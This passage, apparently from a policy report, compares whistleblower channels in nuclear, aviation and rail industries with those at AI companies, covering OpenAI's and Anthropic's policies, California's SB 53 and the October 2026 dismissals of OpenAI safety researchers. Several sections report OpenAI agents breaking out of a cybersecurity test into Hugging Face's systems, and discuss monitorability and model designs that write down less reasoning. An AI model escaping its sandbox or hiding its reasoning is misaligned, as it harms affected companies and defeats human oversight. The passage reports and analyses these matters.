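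External reporters may also have differed from internal ones before they reported. In a separate analysis of 33 people wrongfully fired for reporting, those who had reported outside the organisation had stronger evidence of wrongdoing and had worked there for less time. They experienced more extensive retaliation but tended to be more effective in changing what the organisation did. Managers may retaliate harder because the evidence is strong, and may find newer employees easier to remove. All 33 had lost their jobs, so the analysis cannot show whether reporting externally makes dismissal more likely.

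The reporter's position may also matter. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, a study by Rehg and colleagues, examines gender and power relationships. A senior engineer whom managers need may get a problem fixed internally that a junior colleague would have to take to a regulator.

Ignoring the order of events can be even more misleading. Suppose 100 workers report a problem to their managers, who punish ten of them. Eight of the ten then go to the regulator, along with four others whose managers ignored them. Two-thirds of the workers who went to the regulator have suffered retaliation, compared with about 2 per cent of those who did not. These figures make going to the regulator look extremely dangerous, even though all the punishments happened before anyone went.

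To test this explanation, researchers would need to date each report and punishment, and compare cases of similar gravity. The differences among the 33 dismissed workers give it some support. But reporting externally could also provoke an employer, especially if it leads to a fine or bad publicity. The evidence is good enough to warn workers that those who report externally often fare badly, but it doesn't establish how much of that is due to the choice of channel.

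A different statistic suggests that internal reporting carries the greater risk. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, says that raising a concern internally may therefore increase a person's risk.

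The 90 per cent figure cannot show this without knowing how many people use each route. Here are two invented workforces in which employers punish 90 internal and 10 external reporters:

| | Internal reporters | External reporters | Internal reporters punished | External reporters punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce A | 950 | 50 | 90 (9.5%) | 10 (20%) |
| Workforce B | 800 | 200 | 90 (11.3%) | 10 (5%) |

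Internal reporters make up 90 per cent of the retaliation cases in both workforces, but external reporting is about twice as risky as internal reporting in A and less than half as risky in B. With that share of cases, internal reporting is riskier only if fewer than 90 per cent of all reporters report internally.

Many people also use both routes. Beth Wetzel, the TVA engineer, complained to her supervisor and to the NRC, so a researcher would have to decide which group she belonged in. The figure from Kohn and colleagues still shows that keeping a complaint inside the company does not protect the employee from retaliation. That is a strong reason for laws that protect internal reports, but only a weak reason to choose an external channel.

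### The industrial cases compared

Research on hotlines provides little evidence about channels that can inspect equipment or keep a plant closed. The industrial cases provide more, but few of them had a comparison group.

| Channel | Independence | Power to compel a repair | Identity protection | Outcome measured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC allegations | Government agency, but may ask the company to check a concern | Yes | Usually confidential, except in a retaliation case | Concerns substantiated, fear found in interviews | Good on how cases end, weak on whether the channel changes a workplace |
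| QTC at Watts Bar | Hired and dismissed by TVA | No | Names kept from TVA | Concerns collected | Weak on trust, with no measure before and after |
| Little Harbor at Millstone | Paid by the company, approved by the NRC | Indirect, through the NRC's control of the restart | Names limited to the firm and the NRC | Interviews, surveys and concerns raised | Moderate, but new managers arrived at about the same time |
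| Hanford council | Shared by companies, advocates and neutral members | Only by the company's advance promise | Confidential within the process | Disputes resolved | Weak, based on its own records of selected cases |
| BP ombudsman | Retired judge, paid by BP | No | Unclear | Findings in individual cases | Weak, little beyond single cases |
| ASRS | NASA, paid by the FAA | No | Name removed and original report destroyed | Reports, alerts and replies | Good on continued use, weak on accidents |
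| ASAP | Airline, union and FAA together | Limited | Limited, because the airline takes part | Mainly the number of reports | Weak |
| CIRAS | Outside any one employer, but paid for by the industry | No | Name kept from the employer | Reports that led to changes | Weak to moderate, from its own figures |
| C3RS | NASA takes reports, a joint team reviews them | Limited, as managers approve costly changes | Name removed by NASA | Derailments, injuries, discipline and opinion | Moderate, with comparison sites in two of the four pilots |

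No channel is strong in every column. Ranking them by results would be wrong because they dealt with different problems, and a pilot's misread chart is much easier to discuss than a falsified weld record.

### Reporting, repairs, trust and retaliation

The evidence is strongest on willingness to report. Pilots have used ASRS for 50 years, and staff became much more willing to report at two of the C3RS test sites, though less willing at another. These channels also protected reporters' identities and limited punishment, so their success cannot be credited to the outside recipient alone. The conflicting results of the hotline experiments also suggest that naming an outsider as the recipient is not enough to make people more willing to report.

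Outside channels have also led to repairs, for example at Watts Bar and on Britain's railways. It is much harder to say how often this happens or how many accidents it prevents. Most of NASA's alerts brought no confirmation that anyone had acted on them, and the C3RS evaluations found fewer accidents in only some comparisons.

The power to order repairs probably helps, because managers find it harder to ignore a regulator's order than a letter from NASA. Nobody has compared similar sites using the same channel with and without that power. The nearest thing to evidence is Millstone, where managers acted on old warnings only once the restart depended on doing so.

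A worker may go to an outsider because she does not trust her employer, so trust in the employer has to be judged separately from use of the channel. Millstone is the strongest example of restored trust, but opinion of its managers had begun to improve before Little Harbor could have contributed much. An outside channel can help managers who are already trying to regain their staff's confidence, and it can reveal that their efforts have failed. There is little evidence that it restores trust in managers who carry on as before.

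The claim that outside channels reduce retaliation has the weakest support. Confidential reporting should prevent some retaliation, because managers cannot punish someone for a report unless they know or guess who made it. But managers at Millstone disciplined the valve contractors despite Little Harbor's presence, though Little Harbor helped get the decision reversed. The Hanford council could sometimes get a dismissal postponed. These cases suggest that an outsider can undo or delay retaliation, which helps the worker even if managers attempt it just as often.

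The fall in discipline hearings at one C3RS site mostly concerned workers who had reported their own mistakes, so it does not show what would happen to someone who accused a supervisor of falsifying records. To find out, a researcher would have to follow such accusers for several years and compare their pay, duties and promotions with those of colleagues who saw the same thing and said nothing, which none of the industrial evaluations did.

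## AI developers: the channels that company policy and law now provide

An American AI worker who fears that a new model is dangerous has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to call. She has her employer's reporting line, a California law that took effect in January 2026, some general employment law, and a few charities that will advise her. Most of the company policies and AI-specific laws followed a dispute at OpenAI in the spring of 2024.

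### The Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that April because he no longer trusted it to build advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He estimated that refusing put at risk shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed, so outsiders were unlikely to hear about it from them.

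After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit agreement and to release most former employees from it.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism and not to retaliate against people who disclose risks. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI's spokeswoman pointed to the company's Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline opened two months earlier. But reports to the hotline go to OpenAI, so it did not give staff the outside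 recipient they had asked for.

### One concern, two paths at OpenAI

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. The new policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns, and what happens to a report depends on its category.

A researcher might discover that OpenAI launched a model before her team had finished testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. She would know that the test was unfinished, but she might not know whether anyone had deliberately broken the company's testing rules, which would be misconduct. However, OpenAI (2026) also lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern.

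She can report either kind of concern through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI's Compliance team manages. Compliance can use the line to ask an anonymous reporter questions, and OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would reveal who she is.

If Compliance treats her report as an allegation of misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. The company checks for conflicts of interest and passes a credible allegation to an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy. She gets an update within 30 days of her report, except in extenuating circumstances. For some types of cases, including retaliation cases, OpenAI may also contact her 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has punished her.

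When a researcher raises a safety concern at OpenAI, Compliance and subject-matter experts review whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They may conclude that the right people were involved, or take the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this process "is not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the researcher when the review has ended, but sets no deadline.

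A lighter process makes sense for many safety disputes, because two competent researchers can disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough without anyone having broken a rule. It works less well for the unfinished test. If senior managers knew the test was unfinished and launched anyway, Compliance could properly conclude that the right people had made an informed decision, but the researcher's complaint is that they decided wrongly. The NRC, by contrast, must reach its own conclusion about a worker's concern even when it asks the plant's owner to look into it.

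### Going outside OpenAI

The researcher may report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if she does so in good faith. The policy names several federal agencies, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline.

OpenAI's policy does not offer the same freedom to approach a private organisation. It lists as misconduct the unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties and the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels". In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. OpenAI could therefore investigate the researcher if she took her test results to an independent body of the kind the letter proposed.

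OpenAI's promise against retaliation also has a gap. The company recognises that retaliation can be subtle, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition. A manager who wanted to punish the researcher with a poor appraisal would presumably call it one of these.

A dismissal in January 2026 shows how hard motives are to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right.

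### How a campaign group rated the policy

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its 2024 policy. In a preliminary assessment, AIWI found that the new version significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the larger role for Compliance, because OpenAI's lawyers had previously controlled much of the process and their first duty is to the company. It also welcomed the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines. But the policy's deadlines for acknowledging a report and giving an update apply only to reports of misconduct, so the improvement for someone worried about a model is smaller than AIWI's summary suggests.

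The group found that OpenAI offers no appeal against the result of an investigation and does not explain how independent Compliance is from executives. It also found that OpenAI does not say whether staff could enforce its promises in court, and gives no assurance that it won't use lawyer-client confidentiality to withhold investigation records from a worker who sues.

AIWI has a stake in the subject. It campaigns for companies to publish their policies, advises staff to speak to an independent lawyer before making a serious report, and helps them to do so. It also discussed its findings with OpenAI, which said it had already begun rewriting the policy, so the score of eight does not show how much AIWI influenced the result. But anyone can check AIWI's criticisms against the published policy, which is not possible at most other AI companies.

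### What the other companies have published

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The published part covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public commitments on managing dangerous capabilities. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, the hotline vendor. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or, if they concern that officer's behaviour, to Anthropic's president.

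This is the vendor-hosted arrangement that many ordinary companies use. The officer should understand a technical complaint much better than a typical compliance department would. But a worker who says Anthropic has broken its scaling policy may be criticising work the officer is responsible for, even if she doesn't accuse him personally. Anthropic handled other kinds of misconduct under policies it had not published.

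AIWI's *AI Companies* includes a table of which companies have made their policies public. It credits only OpenAI with a public policy and rates Anthropic "No", possibly because Anthropic's published policy is partial or because AIWI drew up the table before the policy appeared. The table below combines AIWI's findings with scores from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety. The scores come from an index that AIWI dates to January 2026 and cover whether a company has made clear that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements do not prevent safety whistleblowing.

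| Company | Published policy on raising concerns | Score on agreements, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | 7 |
| Anthropic | Breaches of its scaling policy only | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | None, or only fragments | 7 (for Google) |
| Meta | None, or only fragments | 0 |
| xAI | None, or only fragments | 0 |

Whether a company publishes its policy does not establish how good the policy is. There is little outside evidence on Google, but AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that put Google among the bottom three.

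According to AIWI, none of the major AI companies publishes figures on reports received, outcomes or retaliation, so the public cannot tell how often staff use the channels. Anthropic informally shared some information about usage with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, during a review of Anthropic's scaling policy. By comparison, 54 per cent of the 70 companies in a Dutch study published such figures.

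AIWI has interviewed current and former staff of AI companies, and reports that many did not know about their employer's system or did not understand it. One person in its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences", rather than dismissal, for using an official channel. AIWI does not say how many people it spoke to, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity. Their answers show that some staff have these fears, as operators at St. Lucie did, but not how many.

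### Who can use California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the main American law written for this problem. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and forbids them from misleading the public about those risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act's whistleblower section helps enforce these duties.

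The law applies to any "frontier developer", defined as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, has stricter duties. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have passed the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI was large. That count depends on what companies disclose about their training.

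Whether the researcher has protection depends on her job and on what she reports.

If an OpenAI employee reports that the company broke the law, her job hardly affects whether she is protected. California already protected any employee who reported a suspected breach of law to the government or to a manager, and that protection now covers reports of suspected breaches of SB 53. For example, she could report that OpenAI had published a misleading account of its testing or had failed to follow its own published safety framework.

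SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger that involves no violation of law only if she is a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, but a salesman who overhears her discussing a danger does not. LawAI thinks a court might limit the term to a small safety team, or might include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident.

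The law does not protect contractors unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. LawAI considers this a serious omission because AI companies often use contractors to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it. Outside firms that evaluate models get no protection either.

### Which dangers count

A danger that breaks no law must also come from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to happen in one of three ways:

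- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The researcher's biological weapon test fits the first. However, the law would not protect a covered employee who warned that criminals could direct a model to attack a city's hospitals, because a human would be in charge of the attack.

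Sayidali and colleagues illustrate how high the threshold is with an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who saw this coming might have had good reason to expect a break-in, but SB 53 would have required reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic, and damage of a few million dollars would fall far short of that. She would have been better protected if she could point to a broken rule in OpenAI's published framework.

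The workers best placed to notice a new hazard will often be unable to quantify it. A nuclear technician can report an untested valve without estimating how many people its failure could kill.

### The anonymous channel and the board

The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a large developer to give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must give the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

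Under the quarterly rule, concerns reach the directors instead of stopping with middle managers, much as the Hanford council's recommendations went to the company's president. The directors don't have to act on a concern, but they will find it harder to claim later that nobody warned them.

AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, though the company may provide them in practice. OpenAI also says that it does not formally investigate safety concerns, so it is unclear how the monthly update on an "investigation" would apply. OpenAI might reasonably answer that its review counts as an investigation for this purpose.

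An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reported. LawAI points out that an employee could properly report a hunch through the channel, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

### The Attorney General and the courts

A covered employee may also go to a federal authority or to the California Attorney General, who runs a hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline takes the concern outside the company, but the Attorney General's powers are much weaker than the NRC's. The office's task is to refer calls to the appropriate government body for review and possible investigation, and LawAI argues that the office has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change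 its behaviour, and no federal authority has established that such risks are its responsibility.

The Attorney General's staff also need to understand the concerns they receive. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reports that the office announced it was hiring an AI expert. One expert would be a start, but the NRC has inspectors who can visit a plant and examine the equipment that a worker has reported.

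If the company retaliates, the researcher can sue under the same "contributing factor" test that nuclear workers use. The researcher has an advantage over nuclear workers while the case continues, because a judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees.

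The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. Damages and bad publicity are a greater threat to a company with revenue above $500 million.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

Staff in the European Union have broader protection. The EU whistleblower directive covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, as OpenAI notes in an appendix to its policy. Employers must normally acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. These deadlines apply to safety concerns that amount to a breach of EU law, whereas OpenAI's ordinary safety review has no such deadlines.

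The directive also protects workers who go public if they have already reported the problem and seen no appropriate action in the time the law allows. The same protection applies if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for confidential and anonymous reports in November 2025. Staff can therefore approach a specialist regulator, which California does not provide. Under the EU's AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover reports of breaches of the act from August 2026. But the directive protects only reports of breaches of law, so a worker whose employer has complied with every rule may have no protection for warning that the rules are inadequate.

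New York's general whistleblower law is simpler to use than SB 53 for someone in that position. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and that a worker can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if only one person is at risk. The state's separate frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's general whistleblower act also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Worried staff might talk to an auditor, but the auditor's job is to check the company, and it cannot reinstate a dismissed worker.

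| Rule | Who it protects | What they can report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | In force |
| California, general law | All employees | A suspected breach of law | In force |
| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | A breach of law or a danger to the public | In force |
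| EU directive | Staff, contractors, applicants and others | A breach of EU law | In force |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal AI law or a security weakness | Not passed |

### What Congress might add or remove

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have a much better case under that wording than under SB 53. The bill would also stop companies from silencing whistleblowers with confidentiality agreements or forcing disputes into private arbitration.

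In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say that the amendment improves on the standalone bill by adding contractors, though Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the standalone bill as already covering them. Grassley tried to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November. At the start of December lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill. If the protections do not pass before the current Congress ends in January, their supporters will have to introduce them again.

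Other proposals could weaken the state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House published in June, contained its own whistleblower protections. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while keeping general state laws.

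Replacing SB 53 with federal law might leave California's general whistleblower law in place but remove the duties that make it useful to AI workers. If a company no longer had to publish a safety framework and follow it, an employee could not report it for failing to do so. Employees would then depend largely on the federal duties and protections that replaced SB 53.

The draft's authors later split it into 11 bills, and the safety rules are in one of them, the FRONTIER Act. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But by December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal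 one. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change.

President Trump had already tried to restrain the states by executive order in December 2025. The order told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding funds from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order did not repeal SB 53, and employees can rely on that law unless Congress or a court overrides it.

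### Advice from outside the company and the state

Some AI workers may want to know whether their worry is reasonable before they report anything. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously through a secure platform. The worker and AIWI choose the experts together.

The researcher could ask how thoroughly a developer should test a model for biological risks before launching it. A clear answer might keep her from raising a false alarm, or help her show later that she had reasonable cause for concern. But the service is for questions that don't reveal confidential information, so the expert can't look at the model or the test results. The expert can tell her that launching with an unfinished test would be bad practice, but not whether this particular model is dangerous.

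Psst.org, a non-profit for whistleblowers in the technology industry, lets workers deposit information in an encrypted online safe. Its staff can look for others with the same concern, which may help someone who doesn't want to be the only person complaining. Neither service can order a company to delay a launch. Sharing company documents with either could also be risky, because SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include private organisations.

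AIWI's Contact Hub connects workers with specialist charities and lawyers who work for free, and its defence grants help whistleblowers with their costs. A lawyer can tell the researcher which law covers her and how to document her concern without breaking a confidentiality agreement, preferably before she reports it. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the members of the Right to Warn group without charge. Free legal advice would not have compensated Kokotajlo for the shares he was prepared to lose.

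AIWI does not say in its description of these services how many people have used them or what happened to those who did. An advice service has a good reason to keep individual cases confidential, but it could publish totals, as NASA does for the reports it receives from pilots.

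## OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 and the evaluators placed inside AI companies

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lets staff report a danger to a government authority but not to a private organisation. In the summer of 2026 the company brought in two private organisations to investigate an attack by its own AI agents, and some of its researchers had to talk to those organisations as part of their jobs. By early October it had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on that investigation. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

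### From the Hugging Face inquiry to the dismissals

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, examine its internal records of the attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and one outside colleague initially had two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six days. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

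Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. He argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Korbak exchanged messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

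Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, was in touch with Greenblatt about a separate issue, monitorability, which is how well people can oversee an AI model by reading its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it to catch misbehaviour, as OpenAI's investigators did after the attack. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the OpenAI proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

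METR released its report on the attack in late August. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the article "confused". On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

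Within weeks of the article, OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, around 1 October, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

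### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Its research leaders defended the decision in a note of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described in public. They did not say what the breach was, explaining that they generally keep employment matters private and did not think a public argument would resolve anything.

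OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The research leaders also wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising a concern and would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith. They said safety debates at the company happened daily and were often highly critical. Two days earlier, a memo to staff had said the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations the three had made after leaving.

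### The researchers' account

Those recommendations come from a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which the three published on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the company's working norms at the time. OpenAI had never run an investigation like the Hugging Face one and was writing its policies as it went along. The three argue that if conduct that was normal one month can lead to sudden dismissal the next, everyone else at the company has to guess what is allowed.

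OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, and they say it put none of them in writing.

In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but did not tell him which messages it meant. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

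Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he thinks the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work and failed to remove it when she asked, so the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

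All three deny leaking to The Information, as does Greenblatt. The letter adds that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on models that nobody can monitor.

The letter asks OpenAI to keep Altman's promise about evaluators, to preserve monitorability, and to continue letting its researchers talk openly with outside safety organisations. The three also asked the company to write down how employees may work with such organisations. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.

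### Weighing the two accounts

No one disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three after a security investigation, that they had challenged the company on safety beforehand, or that their use of Signal counted against at least some of them. OpenAI's public statements do not identify the information they mishandled or who received it. It is also not publicly known who leaked to The Information, or how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal for work. The treatment of other staff could be the most informative of these, because if OpenAI enforced its rule only against critics, the rule would be a poor explanation for dismissing them.

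Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to the AI newsletter thezvi. The letter itself mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow AI development, so it seems unlikely that anyone was dismissed just for signing. But these three had also tried to influence what the company built and how much outsiders could see, which might have troubled its managers more.

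OpenAI's wish for privacy is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it does not explain why the company would withhold them from the employees concerned, if it did. Those employees cannot answer an accusation without knowing what it is. The letter mentions rumours about a board-level memo that OpenAI had never raised with them.

The deleted messages do not help either side. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but OpenAI had reason to be suspicious of them during a leak inquiry. The researchers can no longer use those chats to show that they leaked nothing.

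Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI also help explain why many outsiders believed the researchers. In January, the company dismissed a senior safety executive soon after she objected to a product launch. Thezvi recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier employee, says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. The company disputes the January case, and neither case shows what happened in October.

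California's SB 53 might protect the warnings that the three gave their managers, but probably not their messages to METR and Greenblatt, who were outside both the company and the government.

The dismissals could frighten other staff whichever account is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, colleagues who do not know what those grounds were may conclude that talking to METR is dangerous. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company. The researchers' warning is plausible, but unlike the NRC's interviews at St. Lucie, it does not show how widespread the fear is.

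### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports and new safeguards it had produced since the attack.

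Bonta blamed the attack on an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His accusation overlaps with the three researchers' fears, but the claims in these two reports concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, not the October dismissals. A ruling against OpenAI on its testing would not establish why it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

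### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with their evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. Altman's promise went further than OpenAI's other commitment on outside evaluation, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed this voluntary agreement in late September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could do either without letting an evaluator talk freely to its staff.

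Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

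Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued. The table summarises both companies' arrangements as Reuters, Mother Jones and thezvi describe them. A reinforcement learning run is a training stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

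| Evaluator | Company | Subject and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
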